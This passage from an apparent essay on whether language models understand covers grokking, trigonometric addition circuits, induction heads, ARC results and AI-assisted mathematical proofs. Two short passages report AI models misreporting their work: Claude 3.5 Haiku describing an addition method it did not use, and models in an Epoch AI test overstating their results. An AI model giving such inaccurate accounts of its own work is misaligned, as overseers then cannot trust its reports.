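Weight decay drives the change. In this experiment, it shrinks every weight by 0.1 percent at each training pass, so a weight would halve in about 690 passes if nothing else changed it. Once the network gets the training sums right, the prediction error has very little effect on the weights, and training favours whatever gives the right answers with the smallest weights. Memorising needs more weight for every extra sum, while a general circuit needs the same amount however many sums there are. In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, weaker decay delayed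 grokking, and networks without weight decay or other regularisation never reached it. With enough training data, the network improved on seen and unseen sums at the same time.

Barez and colleagues describe a prediction that supports this explanation. If training favours whichever of memorising and generalising needs less storage, then a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising when researchers keep training it on a small enough set of examples, because a short list takes less storage than a rule. Experiments confirmed this reversal, which researchers call ungrokking.

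Memorising and generalising may not be entirely separate processes. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler network that adds numbers on a dial with 23 positions. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts out strongest, and best aligned between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, grows fastest and crowds out the rest. They found that the network memorises through a disturbed version of this process, and that weight decay then removes the noise in two further stages. If this also holds for the larger network, its rule developed partly from the weights it first used to memorise.

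### Adding by rotation

The finished network represents each number as an angle. For a frequency k, the number n becomes an angle of 360° × k × n / 113. With k = 1, 55 becomes 175.2° and 71 becomes 226.2°. Their sum is 401.4°, which is one full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13. The network needs no separate step for subtracting 113, because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

The network stores each angle A as a pair of coordinates, cos A and sin A, so it can't simply add two angles. It combines the coordinates using two identities from school trigonometry:

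cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

For 55 and 71, the first formula gives (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) = 0.750, and the second gives 0.662. These are the cosine and sine of 41.4°. According to Nanda and colleagues, attention heads compute some of the products, because a head multiplies its attention weights by the values it reads, and both vary with the input numbers. The feed-forward layer completes the calculation.

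The last step gives every candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Each term subtracts the angle for c from the combined angle and measures how close the difference is to zero. With k = 1 alone, the correct answer 13 scores 1, but 12 and 14 score 0.998, so a little noise could change the answer. Higher frequencies separate neighbours better, but they give nearly the same score to some numbers that are further apart. With k = 14, each step on the dial turns the angle by 44.6°, which lowers the score of 14 to 0.71. But eight steps make almost exactly one full turn, so 21 scores 0.998.

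The network avoids both problems by adding up the scores for five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52:

| Frequency k | c = 13 | c = 14 | c = 21 | c = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Only the correct answer scores 1 at every frequency. The neighbour 14 drops to about −2, and the strongest wrong answers, 29 and 110, reach only 2.59. (The table counts all frequencies equally, whereas the real network gives some of them more weight than others.)

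Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by altering the network. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made its predictions clearly worse. Deleting all the other frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent, which suggests that they contained only leftover noise. The feed-forward layer outputs its result along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing these directions raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 numbers equal probability. Replacing 433 of the layer's 512 neurons with short trigonometric formulas left the accuracy unchanged.

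Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also added by rotation but used other frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31. One compact circuit computes all the sums, including thousands absent from training, and removing it ruins the answers. The claim that networks generalise only through many shortcuts is therefore wrong for this task.

### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change to a network can change the method it uses. Using a dial with 59 positions, they compared an ordinary one-block transformer with a version whose attention weights were fixed, so its attention layer could not multiply its inputs together. They concluded that the ordinary transformer added angles, a method they call the clock algorithm, while the version with fixed attention used a different method, the pizza algorithm.

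The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The midpoint of 12 and 4 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies on the opposite side, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints fall on one line through the centre. Every sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, much like finding which slice of pizza a topping lies on. This requires an absolute value, which a feed-forward layer can compute easily, but doesn't require multiplying the inputs.

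The method breaks down for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums are 4 and 8. This weakness appears as an extra factor in the score:

clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 59)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b) / 59)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 59)

When a and b are nearly opposite, the extra factor is close to zero, so all the candidates score about the same. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention and found that the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in its scores, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula. One circle gave the right answer for only 32.8 percent of sums. Three circles together reached 91.4 percent, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

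Many of the networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. By a strict criterion, only 34 percent of the one-block networks arranged the numbers in circles, and at most 12 percent of those with two to four blocks did. Some placed the numbers along a line or a looping curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not establish how those networks add.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) have since argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the variety is superficial. They compare the way all these networks work to a theorem about remainders. The sum 10 + 6 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so on a 12-hour clock the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 4, so the answer must also be 4, 8 or 12, and only 4 meets both conditions. Each frequency in a network narrows down the answer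 in a similar way, though less sharply, because a prime number such as 113 has no divisors except 1 and itself. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the dial.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), many of the same researchers trained hundreds of networks and re-examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as a clock and one as a pizza. In both, the first layer of neurons received the sum of the two positions on the circle, as the pizza algorithm requires. They conclude that the clock representation is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training. Nanda and colleagues' account of where the multiplication takes place may therefore need revision, even though the formula for the final scores fits well.

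Researchers still disagree about how one of the field's most closely studied networks carries out its rule. The network does only modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a dial. A child who counts on her fingers and one who adds in columns both follow the rule for addition, even though their methods differ. But this variety makes it hard to infer a network's method from its answers, since the "clock" and "pizza" methods both reach perfect accuracy.

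### Addition in full-size models

The small networks were trained only on sums, repeated thousands of times, whereas a language model's training data mixes arithmetic with all kinds of other text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 complete prompts like "226 − 68 =". They swapped activations between prompts and found a circuit in which a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the model build up the answer. The circuit preserved 96 percent of the model's performance, on a measure based on the correct answer's logit, when every other component was fixed at its average value.

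About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 percent, were enough to produce correct answers. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Others are active when one of the two numbers in the problem falls within a certain range. If the correct answer is 158, each neuron whose condition applies makes that answer slightly more likely, and these effects add up. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to a simple pattern of this kind. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorised sums or a general algorithm. They also found these heuristics early in training, with no sign that a different mechanism came first.

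Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, but reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They found that these models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add two numbers, the models combine the two helix positions into the position of the sum, which Kantamneni and Tegmark describe as a form of the clock algorithm. Replacing real activations with ones calculated from the helix preserved much of their effect on the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not establish exactly how the models compute the sum's position from the other two.

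These findings may describe one mechanism in two ways. A neuron could respond to sums that end in 5, such as 36 + 59 = 95, by adding three waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The total is 3 for every number ending in 5 and at most 0.5 for any other whole number. This neuron would look like a heuristic for answers ending in 5 if its activity were plotted against the two inputs, and like trigonometry if waves were fitted to it. Beckmann and Queloz cite both papers as evidence that full-size models calculate with several frequencies.

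The two accounts still disagree about how the neurons are organised. Nikankin and colleagues describe a collection of independent rules, whereas in the trigonometric account the neurons share one representation of number. The substituted helix activations worked, which suggests some shared structure, but this doesn't show that one circuit handles addition in general. Both teams used small numbers, and Nikankin and colleagues chose only prompts that the models answered correctly. The models all date from 2024 or earlier and had to answer without writing out any working.

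#### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, using the method they used for the capital of Texas. They found two paths working in parallel. In the path that estimates the size of the answer, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the path that finds the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

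The estimate can be inaccurate as long as it is off by less than 5. An estimate of 89 would have led the two paths together to favour 85. A child who adds in columns and forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so the wrong answer wouldn't show which method produced it.

The path for the last digit is largely memorised, since it works like a table of all the pairs of digits. But children also learn this table by heart, and they apply a general procedure to it when they add in columns. A model can therefore memorise something and still follow a rule. The more important questions are how much the model has to memorise and how widely it can use what it has memorised. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 and 9 active in texts that contain no explicit sum, including journal citations where the model had to predict the publication year from the volume number.

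When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. That method is correct, but the researchers had found a different one inside the model. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to add because training rewarded it for predicting the right number directly.

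A deflationist can fairly say that the explanation is an imitation of what people write. It gives no evidence about how the model reached its answer, which matters when someone asks a model to justify a medical or legal conclusion. But the mismatch doesn't show that the model fails to understand addition. People are also often wrong about how they reached an answer, and few adults could say how they recall that 7 × 8 is 56. The model can use the method it described, too. If it writes out the column addition before answering, the carried digit becomes part of the text it reads, and later steps can depend on that digit.

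### Whether implementing a rule means grasping it

The circuit's success on unseen sums is the strongest reason Beckmann and Queloz give for crediting it with understanding. Training presented the numbers as unrelated symbols, yet the network learned to place them in a cyclic order and answered almost 9,000 new sums correctly. The circuit is also compact. A full table of answers would take about 87,000 bits, while five frequencies and the formulas above describe the whole calculation. Beckmann and Queloz add that measures of a network's internal complexity typically fall when it groks.

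A weaker reason is that the circuit uses true trigonometric identities, which is supposed to satisfy factivity, the condition that understanding must rest on truths. If every answer in the training data had been one too high, the network could have learned the same rotation with a small shift and used the same identities to answer that 55 + 71 is 14. The identities help explain why the circuit is reliable, but whether its answers are true depends on the data.

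A more serious difficulty is that a pocket calculator also adds with a compact mechanism that works for sums nobody has typed in before, and the logical principles behind its design are true. If implementing a rule were enough for understanding, the calculator would understand addition, which hardly anyone would say it does.

Engineers built the rule into the calculator, whereas the network learned it from examples. To see whether this difference matters for understanding, suppose someone copied the finished weights into a new network that had never been trained. The copy would add in exactly the same way. If the copy understands addition, learning isn't what separates the network from the calculator. If it doesn't, understanding depends on a system's history as well as its mechanism, and examining the circuit can't show whether the system understands. Those who explain representation by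 a system's history of selection might accept this second conclusion, but they would then need to explain why the engineers' choice of a working design doesn't give the calculator a suitable history too.

Another reply is to grant the calculator a very small degree of understanding. This is consistent, but it makes the conclusion about networks much less surprising, because critics of language models seldom deny that computers can carry out rules.

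The calculator can use addition only to produce sums. It can't recognise that a question about train times calls for addition, explain why the order of the numbers doesn't matter, or find the mistake in someone else's working, and neither can the one-block network. The network's angles are multiples of 360°/113, so it couldn't switch to a dial with 114 positions without further training. Nothing connects its symbol for 55 with 55 apples, either. If researchers shuffled the names of the numbers before training, the network could learn the task equally well.

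A system can grasp a rule without being able to state it, just as people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. But it is fair to require that the system use the rule where it is relevant. By that standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a better claim to grasping its rule than the one-block network, even though its mechanism is less elegant, because its feature for adding 6 and 9 also helps it work out the year in a citation that never mentions addition.

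## Whether models can work out a new rule while answering

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned its way of adding during training. A critic can accept that it has this skill and thousands of others, yet deny that a model can solve a kind of problem for which it has no stored procedure. If models fill in stored templates, as Chollet holds, they should fail at such problems. Beckmann and Queloz call the disputed ability fluid understanding, as opposed to the crystallised understanding acquired in training. To test for it, researchers need rules that a model can learn only from the prompt or from the results of its actions. A model's weights don't change while it answers, so any rule it finds must be in its activations or in text it has written.

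### Copying from earlier in the prompt

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) defines in-context learning as acquiring and applying new associations from the input alone. One mechanism behind it is the induction head, the copying circuit that completes random strings as well as familiar names. The copying takes two attention heads, one in an earlier layer than the other (*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, 2024). For example, if a prompt contains the invented words "plim dax", then some other text, then "plim" again, and each word is one token, the circuit predicts "dax" next.

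1. At "dax", the first head attends to the token just before it and adds to the stream at "dax" the information that the previous token was "plim".
2. At the second "plim", the later head's query looks for a position whose previous token was "plim". The key at "dax" matches, so the head copies "dax" into the current stream and raises its logit.

One attention layer can't do this alone, because the stream at "dax" contains nothing about "plim" until the first step is complete. The pair need not appear anywhere in the training text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) notes that these heads can therefore work on unfamiliar material, as long as patterns from early in a text also hold later in it.

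Plain copying isn't enough for most texts. An article about several cities may have "Francisco" after one "San" and "Antonio" after another, and a head that copied equally from both would mix them up. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial sequences with this kind of layered structure. When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Deleting the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little or no difference. Induction heads were therefore necessary for this kind of learning in the two smaller models, but the largest could also do some of it by other means.

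The association between "plim" and "dax" is new, but the model learned the rule "copy whatever came next" during training. An induction head applies this fixed procedure to new material. That refutes the claim that models depend on word sequences from training, but it doesn't show that they can find a new rule.

### Rules that only the examples reveal

Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should answer "late". An induction head has nothing to copy, because "early" hasn't appeared before. The model has to work out what the pairs have in common.

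Todd and colleagues studied prompts like this in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They averaged the outputs of a few attention heads over many prompts that demonstrate one relation, which gave them a single list of numbers called the function vector. When they added this vector to the model's residual stream on a prompt with no examples, the model still tended to apply the relation.

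Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector refers to a function, which later layers carry out. A crude steering direction that directly favoured particular words should still work when added in the last layers, since the unembedding matrix would convert it into higher scores for those words. But adding the vector there did almost nothing, and the drop in effect was sharpest in the largest models. Part of the vector's effect resembles a fixed shift between word meanings, but they found that this part could not explain its effect on the tasks.

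Training text is full of opposites, so a function vector for opposites shows that a model can recognise from examples which familiar rule to use. Patterns among meaningless words are a stricter test. In "lop vik lop, sar dun sar, mef tib", the next word should be "mef", though neither "mef" nor "tib" appears in the earlier groups. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) identifies three stages in how Meta's Llama3-70B finds abstract rules. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads replace words with variables based on how the words relate to each other, so "lop vik lop" becomes A B A. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict the next variable. In later layers, retrieval heads look up the word that variable stands for in the current group. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes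 this as a learned form of variable binding, a temporary link between an abstract symbol and a particular value.

Swapping activations can distinguish such a variable from the word it stands for. Researchers can run the model on a second prompt, with different words in the pattern A B B, and insert the output of its symbol abstraction heads into the model's run on the first prompt. The answer should change from "mef" to "tib" if these heads carry the pattern, but not if they carry only words, because neither word appears in the second prompt.

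This mechanism builds a rule using skills the model learned in training, namely forming variables and continuing sequences. A person who infers from three moves how an invented chess piece travels also relies on old skills, such as counting squares. If a rule counted as new only when none of its parts were familiar, people would never find one either. It seems fairer to judge a system by how many different rules it can put together from familiar parts, and how much those rules can differ from its training examples.

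### The ARC puzzles and games

The ARC benchmarks test this with problems that their designers keep out of the training data. ARC-AGI-2 uses coloured-grid puzzles like the one with the falling blue pixels, each with a few worked examples. ARC-AGI-3 uses turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026.

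| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Leading models | – | Under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports the o3 score, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reports the scores for March 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

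The two setups differ in what a model can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. The weights were the same in both setups, so the low score in the standard setup reflected the loss of working memory as well as the model's ability to find rules.

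GPT-6 Astra's scores support the same conclusion. In the standard setup, reducing its reasoning effort from maximum to medium lowered its score from 62.7 to 38.6 percent, while in the adapted setup its score stayed above 98 percent. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels, so it did not solve them by trying every option.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track its state. Gary Marcus, who had complained that language models lack explicit world models, found this "extraordinarily vindicating". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he accepts that the system creates and uses symbolic world models, and says the key question is how robust this ability is.

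Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system on an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in which it is easier to see where a new rule is stored. The system plays a few moves to test a guess about a game, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, so the system could keep what it learned about a game only in the model's context and these files. It scored 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2, where several agents wrote and tested programs for transforming the grids. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry in that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25 percent, compared with 24.03 percent for the previous year's winner.

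Part of this rise may come from practice. Developers have known the format of both tests for months and can train models on similar puzzles, which would give the models a skill learned in training for exploring unfamiliar games. Human players have such a skill too, and anyone with it still has to work out the rules of each particular game. Researchers would need problems that look nothing like ARC to find out how widely the skill applies.

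### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

An open mathematical problem has no known answer to memorise. On October 6, OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on 372 such problems, out of about 4,000 it had given the model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI classed 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, and 42 percent came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The company later withdrew three of the proofs. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

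In the most important of these results, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives an accessible version of the full hypothesis, which compares the primes with a lottery in which each whole number x above 1 is prime with probability 1/ln x. Under the hypothesis, the count of primes up to n differs from the lottery's expected count by little more than √n. Up to a million, the lottery's expected count is about 78,630 and the actual count is 78,498, a difference of about 130, while √n is 1,000. The version the model proved allows a larger difference.

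Experts who worked through that proof found no new concepts in it. The mathematician Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The model combined those ideas in a way that specialists had missed. A deflationist could still take the lack of new concepts as confirmation that models only recombine what people have written, but someone who defines understanding as a grasp of connections can hardly dismiss the proof on those grounds.

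In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the full Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the theorem is the standard statement of the hypothesis and that several independent programs accept the proof. Aaronson's title plays on the phrase "stochastic parrots", which is hard to take literally after this result, because Lean checks the logic of a proof and fluent writing can't make it accept a wrong one.

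A checker makes guessing more effective. If a model has a 1 percent chance of proving some small step, 300 independent attempts give it a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and Lean will identify the success. However, Lean tests only whether a step is valid, and most valid steps don't help complete the proof. With ten valid choices at each of 100 steps, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ paths, far too many to search without guidance. The model or its human partner therefore has to pick out the promising steps.

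*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement in which Alpöge says that he chose the approach to the proof, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. One step amazed him: Claude suggested applying a construction called a theta lift √X times in a row, where X is the length of the sum they were studying. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses Alpöge's guidance and doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. He is right that the proof is not a clean test of what Claude can do by itself. OpenAI's results are a better test, because almost all of them came from a simple prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

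Nobody has yet explained the proof of the full hypothesis in a way mathematicians can follow. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the version in ordinary language at 60,000 pages. Alpöge had first said it was over 250,000, but later called that figure a joke. If understanding is a kind of compression, as Wilkenfeld proposes, a proof this long is only weak evidence that Claude understands why the hypothesis is true. Hills's list of abilities also separates finding a proof from explaining it well. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly, and it would be informative to see whether Claude can do so itself.

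### Problems without a reliable checker

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a method for training AI as good as one that people had recently developed. Neither model had seen the human method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' reports also overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that models can invent such a method.

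The models got some feedback because they could run experiments. But training runs are expensive, and their noisy results don't show which idea to try next. An ARC game, by contrast, responds to every action immediately. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Marcus adds that fields such as medicine and business have no equivalent of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics.

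One explanation is that models form good hypotheses only when something outside them quickly rejects the bad ones. Another is that models have had more practice on tasks that a program can grade, because companies can train them most easily on those. Epoch's test covers only one method and two models, which newer models have since surpassed, and it can't distinguish between these explanations. But it counts against the idea that success on ARC and in mathematics shows a general ability to find whatever rule or method a problem requires.

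### What the results leave open about mechanism

The new proofs and the hidden games rule out lookup as a full explanation, because no training document contained the answers. They also make shallow shortcuts hard to defend. GPT-6 Astra reached the goal in fewer actions than most people need, in games it had not seen before. Fixed cues learned earlier could explain this only if they were about how to explore, guess and revise, and a large enough set of such cues starts to look like a general method for finding rules.

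Two systems could still reach the same score by different means. One might form a single internal state that represents a game's rule and derive every move from it. The other might write down many mediocre guesses and discard those that fail in the game. The second system relies heavily on its notes and the game's feedback, so it is less clear that the model itself has grasped the rule. However, people also work things out on paper, and we usually still credit them with understanding.

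The notes don't prove how the model chose its moves either. Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition that it had not used, and a model could likewise record a rule that doesn't determine its moves. Researchers could test this without access to the weights by secretly changing one recorded rule, for instance so that a lever turns a block left instead of right. If the next moves follow the altered rule, the note influences those moves. This test wouldn't work for the preserved reasoning in the adapted setup, because outsiders can't read or edit it.

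The circuit findings come from much smaller or older models than the ones behind these results. Researchers found the symbol abstraction heads in Llama3-70B, and the induction-head deletions involved models with at most 3 billion weights. In September, Marcus regretted that scientists did not yet know much about how GPT-6 Astra works. Leech and colleagues point out that only ten of the hundreds of mathematical results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. Even a summary doesn't show which circuits produced the proof. Open models, such as the one in Frieder's system, would be easier to study. Researchers could let that model discover a rule in one game, insert the resulting activations while it plays another, and see whether it starts to act on the rule even though its notes don't contain it.

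## Whether the mechanisms form a unified whole

A model that learned a rule in one game and acted on it in another would connect two pieces of what it knows. Most of the mechanisms described so far handle one piece at a time, such as a bridge, a board position or a sum. If understanding means grasping how things connect, a model could have a good mechanism for each piece and still understand less than its separate skills suggest. Someone who knows that whales are mammals uses that fact to answer a quiz, sort pictures of animals and spot a mistake in a children's book. A model might answer the quiz correctly with one mechanism but sort the pictures with another that relies on fins, and so group whales with fish.

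### Several mechanisms on one task

Beckmann and Queloz accept that language models are disunited in this way. They use the term "motley mix" for many mechanisms of uneven quality that work in parallel on one task. Examples include Othello-GPT's local rules and the two paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

Feed-forward layers and attention heads can both store facts, so a model may have two routes from Michael Jordan to "basketball". This is harmless while both routes lead to the same answer. But if an engineer edited only the feed-forward layers to make Jordan a baseball player, the attention heads would still push the output towards "basketball".

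Mechanisms can favour different answers even in an unedited model. Kim and colleagues (2025) found a circuit that completes arguments such as "All A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are" by suppressing the middle term, B, which leaves C as the answer. This works whatever the letters stand for, so the circuit is a good candidate for a rule the model has grasped. With real words, however, other attention heads bring in general knowledge. In "All cats are fish, all fish are plants, therefore all cats are", the circuit favours "plants", while knowledge about cats favours "animals". If the circuit raised the logit of "plants" by 2 and the other heads raised that of "animals" by 3, the model could answer "animals" even though the circuit had worked correctly. By steering a model's activations, Valentino and colleagues (2025) reduced how much plausibility distorted its judgements of whether arguments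 were valid.

Merullo and colleagues (2025) separated mechanisms in the weights using the curvature of the loss, which measures how steeply the average error rises when the weights move away from their trained values. Curvature is high for weights that many different texts rely on and low for weights that serve one memorised passage, since these hardly affect the average. When they removed the low-curvature part of the weights, the models recited much less of their training text but kept most of their logical reasoning ability, while arithmetic and factual recall suffered more.

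This is good evidence that reciting and reasoning depend on partly different weights. It is weaker evidence of disunity, because separate mechanisms can work together, and we don't usually think a person's understanding is fragmented because memory and reasoning use different brain areas. The syllogism result is a bigger problem for the interpretive view. In that case the model has a sound procedure for the task, but something irrelevant to the argument's validity affects whether that procedure determines the answer.

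### Correct definitions and wrong examples

OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. When it had to write in one, it produced words that did not rhyme, though it recognised this when asked. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this combination potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have impressed a passing empress.

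Their argument starts from why exams work on people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and also write haikus that are wrong in the same way, so a few questions reveal the mistake. To state this precisely, let an interpretation f assign 1 to every text that counts as a correct definition or example of a concept and 0 to every text that does not, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set S of test items for which this holds:

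if a person's f agrees with f* on all of S, then f = f*

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it correctly answers every question on a human exam about the concept but gets other questions about it wrong. In that case, passing the exam is not evidence that the model has the concept.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then asked the models to classify examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, to produce examples that met certain constraints, and to edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. In another test, each model produced an example or a counterexample and then, in a separate conversation, judged which it was. The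 paper doubles the error rates on yes-or-no tasks so that guessing scores 1, but the table gives the rates without doubling.

| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing | Judging its own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |
| Average of all models tested | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

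Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' grasp of concepts is incoherent as well as mistaken. This fits GPT-4o, which contradicted itself on about a third of its own examples. It fits Qwen2-VL less well, because that model was the worst at using the concepts but seldom contradicted itself. Its pattern of errors looks more like a consistent misunderstanding of the kind people have.

A second procedure needed no human graders. After a model had answered a question from a standard test correctly, it wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers. The grades were wrong about 31 percent of the time. In one case, Claude invented a family reunion at which two guests' great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that the guests were third cousins, but disagreed with that answer when asked to grade it.

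The study did not give the same tasks to people, so its claim that people who understood the concepts would not fail in these ways rests on the researchers' reading of examples. Some of the failures seem unlike human ones, since almost anyone who can explain rhyme can find two words that rhyme. But plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet, write a bad one and see that it is bad. Defining something is also easier than producing it under constraints, so a gap between the two does not by itself show that the model has separate concepts. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their error rates can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

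### The same output from a tidy or a fractured network

Behavioural tests can miss disunity if a network's outputs are right. Kumar and colleagues (2025) illustrated this with small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained a second network in the conventional way to draw the same skull. Changing a single weight in the first network could open or close the mouth and leave the rest of the skull intact. Similar changes in the second network distorted the picture in ways that mostly didn't correspond to its parts.

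They call the second network's representation fractured, because several unconnected parts do work that one mechanism could do, and entangled, because unrelated things share a mechanism. They hypothesise that conventional training may produce such representations in large models too, and that this would hamper generalisation and creativity even when test scores are high.

A network that learns one picture gains little from organising information for reuse, whereas a language model has to use information about France in questions about wine, football and war. The skull example therefore shows that correct output doesn't guarantee a well-organised network, but not that language models are like the second network. Researchers can test whether they are by changing one internal state and checking whether all the answers that should depend on it change together.

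### A shared set of representations

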